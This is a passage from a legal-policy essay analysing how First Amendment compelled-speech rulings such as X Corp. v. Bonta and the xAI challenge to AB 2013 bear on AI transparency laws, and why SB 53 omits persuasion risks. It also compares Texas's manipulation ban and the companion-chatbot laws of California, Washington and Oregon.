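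California argued that the assessments were about how companies managed data and did not force them to express any message. Smith answered that a company must decide what is harmful before it can estimate the chance that a child will see harmful material. He used the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service then shows more material on the subject. To assess that risk, the company has to decide what sort of content about eating disorders hurts children.

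The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that a company looking for content that might distress a minor would have to consider news about war and school shootings, mental health forums, and a teenager's own post about being rejected by a college.

AB 587 required companies to report on rules they had already written, but the Design Code went further and required them to form new judgments. The panel held that this compelled them to speak, and that a company's opinion on how its service might expose children to harmful content was neither commercial speech nor "purely factual and uncontroversial". A risk assessment can therefore be compelled opinion even if nobody tells the company what to conclude.

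The duty to reduce the risks also weakened the state's case, because the obvious way to reduce the risk that children will see certain content is to hide that content. Smith wrote that the law "deputizes" companies as censors. He thought California could instead have encouraged companies to offer voluntary filters, taught families to use them, or relied on existing criminal laws.

The court ruled against the reports even though they were confidential. Smith wrote that confidentiality might lighten the law's burden on speech, but that it also made the reports less useful for informing the public. This weakens the idea that SB 53's drafters could have safely included persuasion by having companies report on it privately to the state.

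The panel did not reject risk reports in general. Defenders of the Design Code had warned the ruling would endanger similar assessments under California's main privacy law. Smith replied that counting customers' requests to delete their data was very different from judging harm to children. He added that making businesses measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". The Design Code's requirement was a problem because the risk in question was children seeing disfavored speech.

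SB 53 mostly concerns other types of risk, but a persuasion clause would at least invite the objection that defeated the Design Code reports.

### A rule against manipulative design

The Design Code also came close to banning manipulation. It barred companies from using "dark patterns" to get children to give up personal information or privacy protections, or to do anything that a company knew, or had reason to know, was materially detrimental to their health or well-being. California law defines a dark pattern as a user interface that has the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". This definition depends on how the influence works, not on what the user ends up believing.

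In 2024 the panel was less critical of this ban than of the reports. Smith wrote that it was unclear whether a dark pattern counts as protected speech, and far from certain that the ban was content-based. Design experts had given the court examples of dark patterns, such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos. The panel lifted the injunction against the ban and sent the question back to the trial court.

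The same judges considered the ban again in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), decided on March 12, 2026. This time they kept it blocked because they found it probably too vague to be constitutional, as the law firm Cooley explains in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The duty to write impact assessments is also still not in effect, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*.

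The vagueness ruling came more than five months after Newsom signed SB 53 and one day after New York's legislature finished work on its amended RAISE Act, so it cannot explain why either law omits persuasion. In 2025 a drafter could still have read the 2024 opinion as mildly encouraging for a rule on manipulative methods.

A trial judge had already blocked the entire Design Code in September 2023, partly because she thought its risk reports would fail even the intermediate test for commercial speech. SB 1047 appeared in February 2024 with a list of dangers that omitted persuasion. By then, its drafters could have known of one ruling against compulsory risk reports and one, Shubb's, in favor of content-moderation reports, and a cautious lawyer could have found reason to worry. But the drafters also included an open-ended category of other grave threats, which such a lawyer would probably have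 cut before leaving out persuasion.

### Does disclosure leave speech untouched?

Supporters of AB 587 had a reasonable case. Users can't easily choose between platforms without knowing what each one removes. The law did not require platforms to remove or keep any post, and a company with no policy on misinformation could say so. Gabriel argued that if Twitter had nothing to hide, it should not have objected to the law.

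Smith considered it immaterial, or at least not decisive, that a company could report having no policy, because any answer would bring criticism. A platform that defined hate speech broadly would anger some users, and one that declined to define it would face complaints that it moderated too little. The law also compelled speech from the company itself, which has its own First Amendment rights.

Some critics went further, saying pressure was the law's real purpose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who warned in 2022 that the bill told platforms to make special decisions about the listed categories to please regulators. It also quotes Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt, who described transparency under AB 587 as a weapon to get companies to moderate content that California disliked.

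The panel took account of the pressure but refused to consider whether officials had intended it. X had cited legislative history and statements by the attorney general, but Smith wrote that officials' intentions played no role in the merits of the challenge. If intentions count for little in such a case, mentioning persuasion in SB 53's legislative findings would have carried less legal risk than a drafter might have feared.

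New York passed nearly the same law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires social media companies to disclose how they deal with hate speech, extremism, harassment, disinformation and foreign political interference. It took effect in June 2025, nine months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. X sued that month, calling the act a "carbon copy" of AB 587, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two of the act's sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, accused the company of using the First Amendment as a shield against accountability.

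On August 26, 2026, Judge John Cronan of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed X's suit against New York's law, accepting the argument that had failed in California. He rejected X's claim that the law threatened it with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech" (Stempel, 2026). In his view, companies only had to "speak truthfully about their offerings", and "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" to that (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation*, 2026).

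Smith saw such a report as a company stating its political views, while Cronan saw it as a business describing its service. Cronan is a trial judge, so his ruling carries less weight than an appeals court's. But the Second Circuit, which covers New York and would hear any appeal by X, does not have to follow Smith's Ninth Circuit ruling.

New York has a related law, which requires social networks to have a policy for responding to "hateful conduct". Challengers sued shortly before it took effect, and a federal judge blocked it, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). One of them was Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog and had filed a brief supporting X in the California case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. In June 2026 New York's highest court sided with the state, concluding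 that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment because companies need not adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) notes that the decision will affect how the Second Circuit handles the federal lawsuit.

Hochul signed the final RAISE Act before either New York decision was issued. When legislators passed the original act in June 2025, *X Corp.* was the leading appellate decision on this kind of report. Later that month, X sued New York over the Stop Hiding Hate Act. The state defended the law, and the law's sponsors did not sound worried, although Bores and Gounardes may have been more cautious about the RAISE Act.

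### What legislators knew in July 2025

California legislators knew about *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The clearest evidence is the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 15 hearing. SB 243 was state senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or romantic partners. The bill would have required their operators to report each year how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject.

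The staff called *X Corp.* "particularly instructive" under the heading "Constitutional concerns". They wrote that SB 243's reporting rule, like AB 587's, required companies to count certain kinds of expression, which a court might see as a burden on decisions about what chatbots should say. But the SB 243 rule dealt with suicide risk instead of politics and, unlike AB 587, did not make companies define controversial categories. The staff reported that Padilla was interested in narrowing the language to fit the ruling. They were more confident about a requirement that chatbots identify themselves as artificial, which they expected to pass the Zauderer test.

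The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the committee that several parts of the bill would face strict scrutiny and fail it. These included the limits on rewards designed to keep users engaged and the requirement to have a protocol for users who mention suicide.

At the hearing, Padilla said he would keep working on the First Amendment issues and had tried to write the language "very narrowly", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). Several other lawmakers acknowledged that day that their bills could face difficult challenges in federal court. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said she had accepted amendments narrowing an age-verification bill to make it more likely to survive. A later Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, repeated the concern about compelled speech.

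These legislators responded to the case law by rewriting their clauses while still covering the same subject, and they left a written record of doing so. If Wiener had considered a persuasion clause for SB 53 and worried about *X Corp.*, he could have rewritten the clause too.

The Assembly's privacy committee held its hearing on SB 53 the next day, and its staff did not mention *X Corp.* in their analysis. If SB 53 had returned to the judiciary committee after Wiener added the publishing duties, that committee's staff would probably have examined the new reports as they had examined Padilla's. But they might have found little to criticize, because SB 53 had no persuasion clause.

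The case was familiar outside California too. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois, the other two states that now use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, had both joined a friend-of-the-court brief in *X Corp.*

The trade groups' silence about free speech is harder to explain. The judiciary staff's summary of the industry coalition's complaints about SB 243 covers the bill's scope, costs and penalties but includes no constitutional objection, although the staff raised one themselves a few pages earlier. Chamber of Progress, at least, probably knew about the free speech argument, because it had joined a brief in the Design Code case before it objected to SB 53 on other grounds.

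## The training-data case and what a persuasion clause would face

On December 29, 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a different AI transparency law. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, and that ruling is the closest guide so far to how a court might treat a required report on AI persuasion.

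### What AB 2013 requires

Newsom signed AB 2013 in late September 2024, about three weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's content-moderation reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, which reprints much of the ruling on AB 2013, lists the twelve topics a summary must cover, including who supplied or owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned it.

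The law covers systems released since January 2022 and applies to companies of any size, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A developer can comply with a very general summary. OpenAI's, for instance, sorts its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now goes by SpaceXAI, called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argued that California was taking its property by exposing trade secrets, that the law was too vague, and that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment.

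### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. On the speech claim, he first had to decide whether the summaries required by AB 2013 were commercial speech. The summaries do not propose a sale, but the Ninth Circuit has sometimes treated a required disclosure as commercial because it informs people about an "actual or potential" transaction. Bernal thought the summaries did so, since someone choosing between Grok and its rivals could use them to decide which model to trust.

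xAI replied that the law's real target was its models' opinions. By exposing the data that goes into Grok, the company argued, California hoped to influence the views that come out. It pointed to a phrase in the bill's legislative history about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases".

Bernal was not persuaded. The phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. He found nothing in the text to suggest a plan to regulate or censor models because of their training data. A customer might want to know, for nonpolitical reasons, whether a model had learned from a certain kind of medical data. Other customers might avoid a model because they thought its data was politically biased, but he considered that their right.

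This answer would be less useful to a state defending a persuasion clause, because Bernal could say that AB 2013 was not aimed at what models tell people, and a persuasion clause would be. He also looked at who had said what in the legislative history, although the *X Corp.* panel had treated officials' intentions as irrelevant. He did not say that the same phrase from a legislator would have changed the result. Still, a cautious drafter could take the exchange as a reason to keep persuasion out of SB 53's findings as well as its duties.

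Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy the lenient Zauderer test. But the Supreme Court has mostly used that test for rules against misleading advertising, and a training-data summary is not an advertisement. He therefore applied the stricter, intermediate Central Hudson test.

California did well enough under that test to avoid an injunction. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little help with important decisions, or that California asked for more than it needed. Consumers' curiosity is not generally a sufficient reason to compel speech. To get an injunction, though, xAI had to show that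 it was likely to win, and it had relied too much on what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

He was unconvinced by the vagueness claim. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but its own complaint used the word throughout without apparent difficulty.

### The appeal

xAI appealed on March 17, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but the judges could say a good deal about the First Amendment in deciding that.

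xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, answered that drug companies have no economic reason to publicize side effects either. It added that xAI's own lawyers had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

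xAI also disputes Bernal's use of *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-price reports. Oregon's companies report to a state agency, it says, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public. The nonprofit replied that the Oregon agency publishes what it receives unless the information is a trade secret.

The nonprofit has a strong argument that Bernal applied too strict a test. The Ninth Circuit held in its 2019 decision on cell phone warnings that Zauderer can apply even when the state is not trying to prevent deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also favors a relaxed standard for accurate information about products, according to its page on the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

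At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If anything a customer might find useful counts as commercial speech, a state could demand almost any information, which is why the *X Corp.* panel rejected usefulness as a sufficient reason.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low". But *Stolfi* may not stand. In February 2026, the drug manufacturers petitioned the Supreme Court to review it (PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026)), and a related request was still pending there in July.

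### Advice for drafters

In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI drew on the case to advise legislators to ask companies for facts instead of judgments, and to tie each disclosure to a product and its development or use. They also advised against making a company adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. On this view, a law requiring companies to disclose where training data came from is easier to defend than one requiring them to say whether the data is biased.

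They also suspect that judges are drawing an unacknowledged distinction, since courts seem more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with those that suggest it is harmful. A persuasion clause could fall on either side, depending on whether it requires disclosure of what a model can do or of how dangerous that is.

Their last warning is that a badly designed statute may lose in court and set a precedent that makes other, better statutes harder to defend. That gives AI safety advocates a reason to avoid a weak persuasion clause, even if a court could strike it out and leave the rest of SB 53 in force.

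SB 53 follows some of this advice. Developers describe their own assessments in their own words, and the state does not tell them which tests to run. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the act for never defining an adequate assessment. Leaving this undefined also makes the act easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge, because the state is not dictating what developers say. But an assessment of catastrophic risk is still a judgment, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to ask for judgments.

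### Three possible persuasion clauses

Suppose California had added one of three clauses to SB 53. No court has ruled on any of them, so the estimates below are only analysis. They assume a lawsuit in the Ninth Circuit under the precedents of late 2026.

| Clause | Commercial speech? | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Large-scale manipulation of political beliefs" as a catastrophic risk | Probably not | Strict scrutiny | Probably fails |
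| (b) "Inducing people to commit violence or self-harm" as a catastrophic risk | Probably, but arguable | Central Hudson, perhaps Zauderer | Probably survives if limited to unlawful violence |
| (c) A duty to publish any persuasion tests the developer already runs | Probably | Central Hudson or Zauderer | Probably survives |

### Political manipulation

Clause (a) would do very little if legislators simply added it to the list. The definition's other requirements would still apply, so developers would report only on political manipulation that could foreseeably cause mass casualties or enormous property damage in a single incident. A model that swung a governor's race with invented scandals would not count. To cover such a model, legislators would have to exempt the clause from the thresholds, and California could then no longer cite deaths or property damage as the harm it was trying to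 prevent.

If the laws covered political manipulation, a developer would have to assess the risk, explain how it reduces that risk, and publish a summary with each new frontier model. Suppose its tests showed that users who discuss rent control with the model tend to turn against the policy. The model's facts are accurate, but it gives more space to the arguments against rent control than to those in favor. The developer would have to decide whether this is manipulation, and either answer would take a position on what a fair political argument looks like.

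The *X Corp.* panel objected to something very close to this when California made platforms say whether they had rules on hate speech and misinformation. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the appellate law newsletter Part of the Appeal, reads *Stolfi* the same way. It concludes that a reporting requirement gets strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it makes the company take a political or ideological position. Clause (a) would probably make a company take such a position.

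California's best reply would be that persuasiveness is a feature of the product, and that customers might want to know if a model tends to change people's politics, just as they might want to know about bias in its training data. I find this fairly convincing as an argument for publishing test results, but less so as an argument for clause (a), because SB 53 also requires developers to carry out the safeguards they describe. The obvious way to reduce political manipulation is to change what the model says about politics, and Bernal declined to block AB 2013 partly because he saw no attempt to do that.

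Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in fair elections, as Judge Mendez accepted in the California deepfake case. But a challenger could argue that the state should have tried something milder first, such as clause (c). The challenger could also argue that "manipulation" is vague, and would have a better case than xAI did with "dataset", a word that engineers use every day and mostly agree on.

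The same wording might fare better in New York. Judge Cronan's August 2026 decision treated reports on hate speech and disinformation as ordinary descriptions of a service, and a judge who agreed with him might treat a report on political manipulation the same way.

### Violence and self-harm

Clause (b) looks more like a product warning. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to kill themselves, a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use it would want to know, just as a patient would about a drug's side effects. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Stolfi* that courts often treat required disclosures about a particular product as commercial speech, even when the seller would prefer not to make them.

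The clause also avoids most of the legal problems that defeated the risk reports in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. That law required covered companies to decide which content was harmful to children. Here the legislature would have named the harm itself, and that harm is an act rather than an idea, so a developer can disapprove of it, as with murder, without entering a political debate.

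Zauderer might still not cover an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a massacre next year. That estimate is a guess, unlike a report of how often the model encouraged self-harm in 10,000 test conversations. A court that thought the guess was not "purely factual" could apply Central Hudson, under which the state could easily show its interest in preventing deaths.

Read literally, though, a clause about inducing people to commit violence would cover a chatbot that talks a young man into joining the army. Limiting the clause to unlawful violence would fix that but leave a harder problem. The First Amendment protects much speech in favor of violence, such as an essay defending armed revolution, and a cautious developer might train its model to refuse to write one. California could answer that the clause covers talking people into acts, not writing essays, but the two can be hard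 to tell apart.

The Assembly's judiciary staff would probably have had doubts about clause (b) too, since they had compared a companion-chatbot bill's reports on suicidal conversations to the ones in *X Corp.*

Like clause (a), clause (b) would cover few cases if the thresholds stayed. Suicides usually happen one at a time, in different places and for different reasons, so the single-incident rule would exclude nearly all of them. The clause would cover only cases where a chatbot talks a group of people into a massacre or a mass suicide.

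### Publishing existing tests

Clause (c) would not change the definition of catastrophic risk. It would require only that a developer publish its methods and results if it has measured how well a released model changes people's minds. A developer might report, for example, that after ten minutes with the model, people's support for a proposed tax moved by an average of six points on a 100-point scale.

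That is a fact about a product, which the developer has already stated in its own words. The developer need not call the result manipulation or say that it is bad, and some customers, such as advertising agencies, might buy the model because of it. The *X Corp.* panel suggested that a platform's existing policies could be commercial speech even though its opinions about them were not, and existing test results are at least as factual as existing policies. Bernal's reasoning about AB 2013 would apply with little change.

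A court would still take some objections seriously. The *X Corp.* court also blocked a requirement to report plain counts of removed posts, because the state had chosen the categories, and a persuasion clause would likewise single out a subject. "Persuasion" is a less loaded category than "misinformation", but a challenger could ask why the state wants these tests and not others. California would also need to show that customers can use the results. And it would have to define a persuasion test, because otherwise a company that tests which of two fundraising emails raises more money might have to publish the result.

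The larger weakness is practical, because a developer that runs no persuasion tests would have nothing to publish, so the clause would reward companies for not testing. A state could fix that by requiring tests, but then it would have to decide what a good test measures, and the clause would lose some of its legal advantage.

Clause (c) makes it harder to blame the First Amendment for the fact that SB 53 omits persuasion entirely. Bernal's refusal to block AB 2013 came too late to help Wiener, but *X Corp.* had distinguished between existing policies and new opinions a year before Wiener finished the bill. A lawyer who thought clause (a) was too risky could have offered him something like clause (c) instead. Fear of a lawsuit could explain why SB 53 does not list political manipulation, but not why nobody seems to have proposed a safer clause on the same subject.

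### Is SB 53 itself safe?

SB 53's coverage of the risks it does list is easier to defend. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a technical question, and a developer can answer it without taking sides in an election. The remedy is also less troubling, because a model's refusal to explain how to make the nerve agent removes no argument from public debate.

Even so, SB 53 is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than AB 2013. A training-data summary describes what a company has already done, while a catastrophic-risk assessment predicts what might happen. Experts disagree about some of those predictions, especially those about loss of control. The connection to a sale is also weaker, since most of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe would never have been customers. California could respond that a business choosing a model has good reason to care whether the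 developer can control it.

The nearest parallel may be California's SB 261, a climate law that applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure SB 53 uses for large developers. Every two years, these companies must publish a report on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. A trial judge declined to block the law in August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53. In November the Ninth Circuit blocked it during the appeal without giving a reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025).

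The court did not block a companion law that requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The law firm FBT Gibbons inferred that the judges were more worried about narrative reports than about measured quantities (*Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*). At oral argument in January 2026, the panel explored where to draw the line between standardized data and "judgment-driven narrative" (FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*). SB 53's risk assessments are mostly judgment-driven narrative. The court did not explain its order, so the order is weak evidence of what the court thinks, but it would worry me if I were defending SB 53.

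The state would have good arguments too. The glyphosate warning that the Ninth Circuit rejected required companies to link a product to cancer, a link many scientists disputed. Under SB 53, a developer that honestly and reasonably believes its model poses almost no catastrophic risk can say so. That difference alone would not decide the case, because a panel blocked the Design Code reports even though companies could reach their own conclusions in them. But the same panel said that requiring businesses to measure certain other risks might be acceptable.

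If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California would have a strong interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more trouble showing that public reports are necessary, since the state could run its own tests or ask for the assessments in confidence.

No First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act was known by early December 2026. This means little for New York, because the amended act is not yet in force. SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026, and xAI is the most obvious challenger. In April it brought another First Amendment case, against Colorado's law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI complained that the law would compel speech on contentious public issues (Insurance Journal, 2026).

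Yet xAI seems to have accepted SB 53 for now. Its frontier AI framework, the kind of document SB 53 requires, is dated December 30, 2025, one day after the company sued over AB 2013. xAI may see nothing in SB 53 worth fighting, which would suggest that the narrow list has kept the act out of court. It may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) warned in January that the company's arguments, if they succeeded, would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question.

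## State laws that do name manipulation: Texas and the companion-chatbot acts

State legislators appear willing to name manipulation in AI laws, but only some kinds of it. On June 22, 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed an AI law with a section titled "Manipulation of Human Behavior". SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill at the time, and Wiener had more than two months left to change its list of dangers. In 2026, Washington and Oregon restricted how chatbots may play on children's emotions.

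### What Texas prohibits

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" commit physical self-harm, harm someone else or engage in criminal activity.

The section protects adults as well as children. It applies to companies of any size and has no casualty threshold. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. If the violation can't be fixed, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000.

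The section is much narrower than it looks because it requires intent. If a company designs a chatbot to keep lonely users talking and the chatbot encourages one of them to kill himself, the company probably has not broken the law, because it intended only to hold his attention. Someone who built a chatbot to recruit bombers would have broken it. The act also shields a developer when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition wrote in *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) that intent to cause harm would be "very hard to prove".

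Requiring intent brings the section closer to the incitement exception, but Texas does not require the harm to be likely or imminent, and "encourage" is broader than "incite". Self-harm fits the exception especially badly because suicide is not a crime. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a state ban on advising or encouraging suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it. Five years later Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. Some encouragement is therefore punishable, but the Texas section probably covers speech that the Constitution protects.

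Under a separate clause, the act may not be construed to impose a requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, "including the right of free speech". Read literally, the clause could cancel the manipulation section for almost any chatbot, since chatbots work by producing words. A court would more likely treat the clause as a reason to read the section narrowly.

### The broader first bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from the Dallas suburbs, filed his first version of the Texas law, *H.B. No. 1709*, in December 2024. It would have banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective or the effect" of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban would have applied only if the technique also led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused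 or was likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. The law firm Fulton Jeang notes in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) that this wording closely followed the European Union's AI Act.

The two versions differ in how they would treat the imaginary chatbot that talks parents out of measles vaccination. Under the first bill, Texas could have argued that the chatbot won parents' trust to exploit it, impaired their judgment and caused children's deaths. The state would not have had to prove that the company wanted anyone to fall ill. The enacted law almost certainly does not cover the case, because the company wanted parents' attention and did not intend them to harm their children.

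HB 1709 also proposed that companies report manipulation risks to the state, six months before Wiener added reporting duties to SB 53. A developer that knew, or should have known, that its "high-risk" system posed a risk of "deceptive manipulation or coercion of human behavior" would have had to investigate and inform the attorney general in writing. High-risk systems were those that weighed heavily in decisions about things like jobs, housing or medical care, and the bill exempted many chatbots that only answered questions.

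Capriglione scrapped the bill and filed a new one, *H.B. No. 149*, on March 14, 2025. As filed, it split the ban on manipulation into two narrower ones and added a long section on political speech.

| Version | Manipulation | Free speech |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1709, December 2024 | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | General free-speech clause |
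| HB 149 as filed, March 2025 | Intentionally inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime; intentional deceptive trade practices | General clause, and a ban on political viewpoint discrimination by AI |
| HB 149, House committee version | Intentionally inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime | As filed, with an exception for speech that breaks a company's terms of service |
| HB 149 as enacted | Same as the House committee version | General clause, and a ban on AI whose sole intent is to impair constitutional rights |

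### Why Texas narrowed its bill

Free speech does not seem to have been the main reason. Free-market and libertarian groups had attacked the first bill as a "blue-state model that hampers innovation", according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Much of HB 1709, like a law Colorado had passed, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025) reported that fellow Republicans considered that language too restrictive. The Transparency Coalition blamed technology lobbyists, who it said had grown bolder after President Trump returned to office.

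The firm Fulton Jeang objected to the manipulation section itself, mostly for being vague and resembling European law. It called the old wording "swampy" and "subliminal techniques" an opaque concept. It hoped the new approach would benefit freedom of speech, as well as the economy, culture and human welfare.

Other critics raised free-speech concerns about other parts of the bills. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the first bill, told Fortune (2025) that he had such concerns about its ban on systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes. The First Amendment objections to the second bill were about a section meant to protect political speech. It would have stopped online services from using AI to remove or restrict users because of their political speech. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had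 "more or less" rejected such provisions. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told a House committee that Texas was trying to relitigate its 2021 law on social media moderation.

NetChoice also complained that the bill's unclear definition of intent would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The committee's version added the shield for developers whose systems other people misuse. The *Bill Analysis* from the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency lists this change and the removal of the ban on deceptive trade practices without explaining either. Texas law already prohibited deceptive trade practices, so legislators may have found that ban redundant.

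By May 20 the viewpoint section was gone too. The version described in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) instead bans AI systems developed with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. The ban probably has little effect, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, but Capriglione presented it as an important protection in remarks quoted by Texas Scorecard. The enacted law also creates a council whose tasks include looking for AI tools designed to censor users or competitors.

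Texas politicians were thus alert to censorship throughout, but they still named manipulation, which was politically safe as long as it concerned suicide and crime. The House passed its version of the bill 146 to 3, and the Senate passed an amended one 31 to 0. In the same session, hard-line conservatives fiercely opposed a bill to require disclosure of altered media in political ads. They said it policed speech and could let the state jail people over silly memes, according to The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025).

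### California's companion-chatbot law

California's Legislature was working on a manipulation bill at the same time as SB 53. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025 and amended it on September 4, the day before Wiener's last amendments to SB 53. Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13. According to the Legislature's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the bill was meant to address the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots.

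The enacted law does not prohibit manipulation, however. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue.

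When Padilla defended his "very narrowly" tailored language at the July hearing, SB 243 still limited the use of rewards designed to keep users engaged. The final law dropped those limits. It also dropped the requirement to count suicidal conversations, which the judiciary committee's staff had compared to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Companies now have to report only their protocols and how often they refer users to crisis services.

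Free speech concerns probably explain why the reports now count something the company did (referrals) instead of what people and chatbots said to each other.

The limits on rewards are a harder case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned that they would fail strict scrutiny, but companies that profit from users' attention also had reason to dislike them. TechNet's public objections were to the bill's scope and penalties. Its lobbyist, Robert Boykin, told the committee that the definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to include Google's Gemini, the Daily Journal reported. Still, a rule against a manipulative technique was dropped from the bill after the Foundation objected to it on First Amendment grounds. If legal risk explained the absence of persuasion from SB 53, we would expect the same sequence there, but that bill's record shows no sign of it.

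Supporters of SB 243 said openly that the law would limit what chatbots say. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, testified for the bill several times. After Newsom signed it, she said in a statement released by Senator Padilla's office that a companion chatbot would no longer be "able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide". Her statement overstates what the law does, but it suggests that nobody in this setting worried much about being accused of censorship.

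### Washington and Oregon go further

Washington and Oregon passed stronger companion-chatbot laws in March 2026. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

Washington's law requires a company to take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" if it knows that a user is a minor or aims its chatbot at minors. The bill as amended by the House, the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". IAPP's *A view from DC* gives examples from the law's list, including mimicking a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the law also bars chatbots from claiming to be human and requires hourly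 reminders to minors that the chatbot is artificial.

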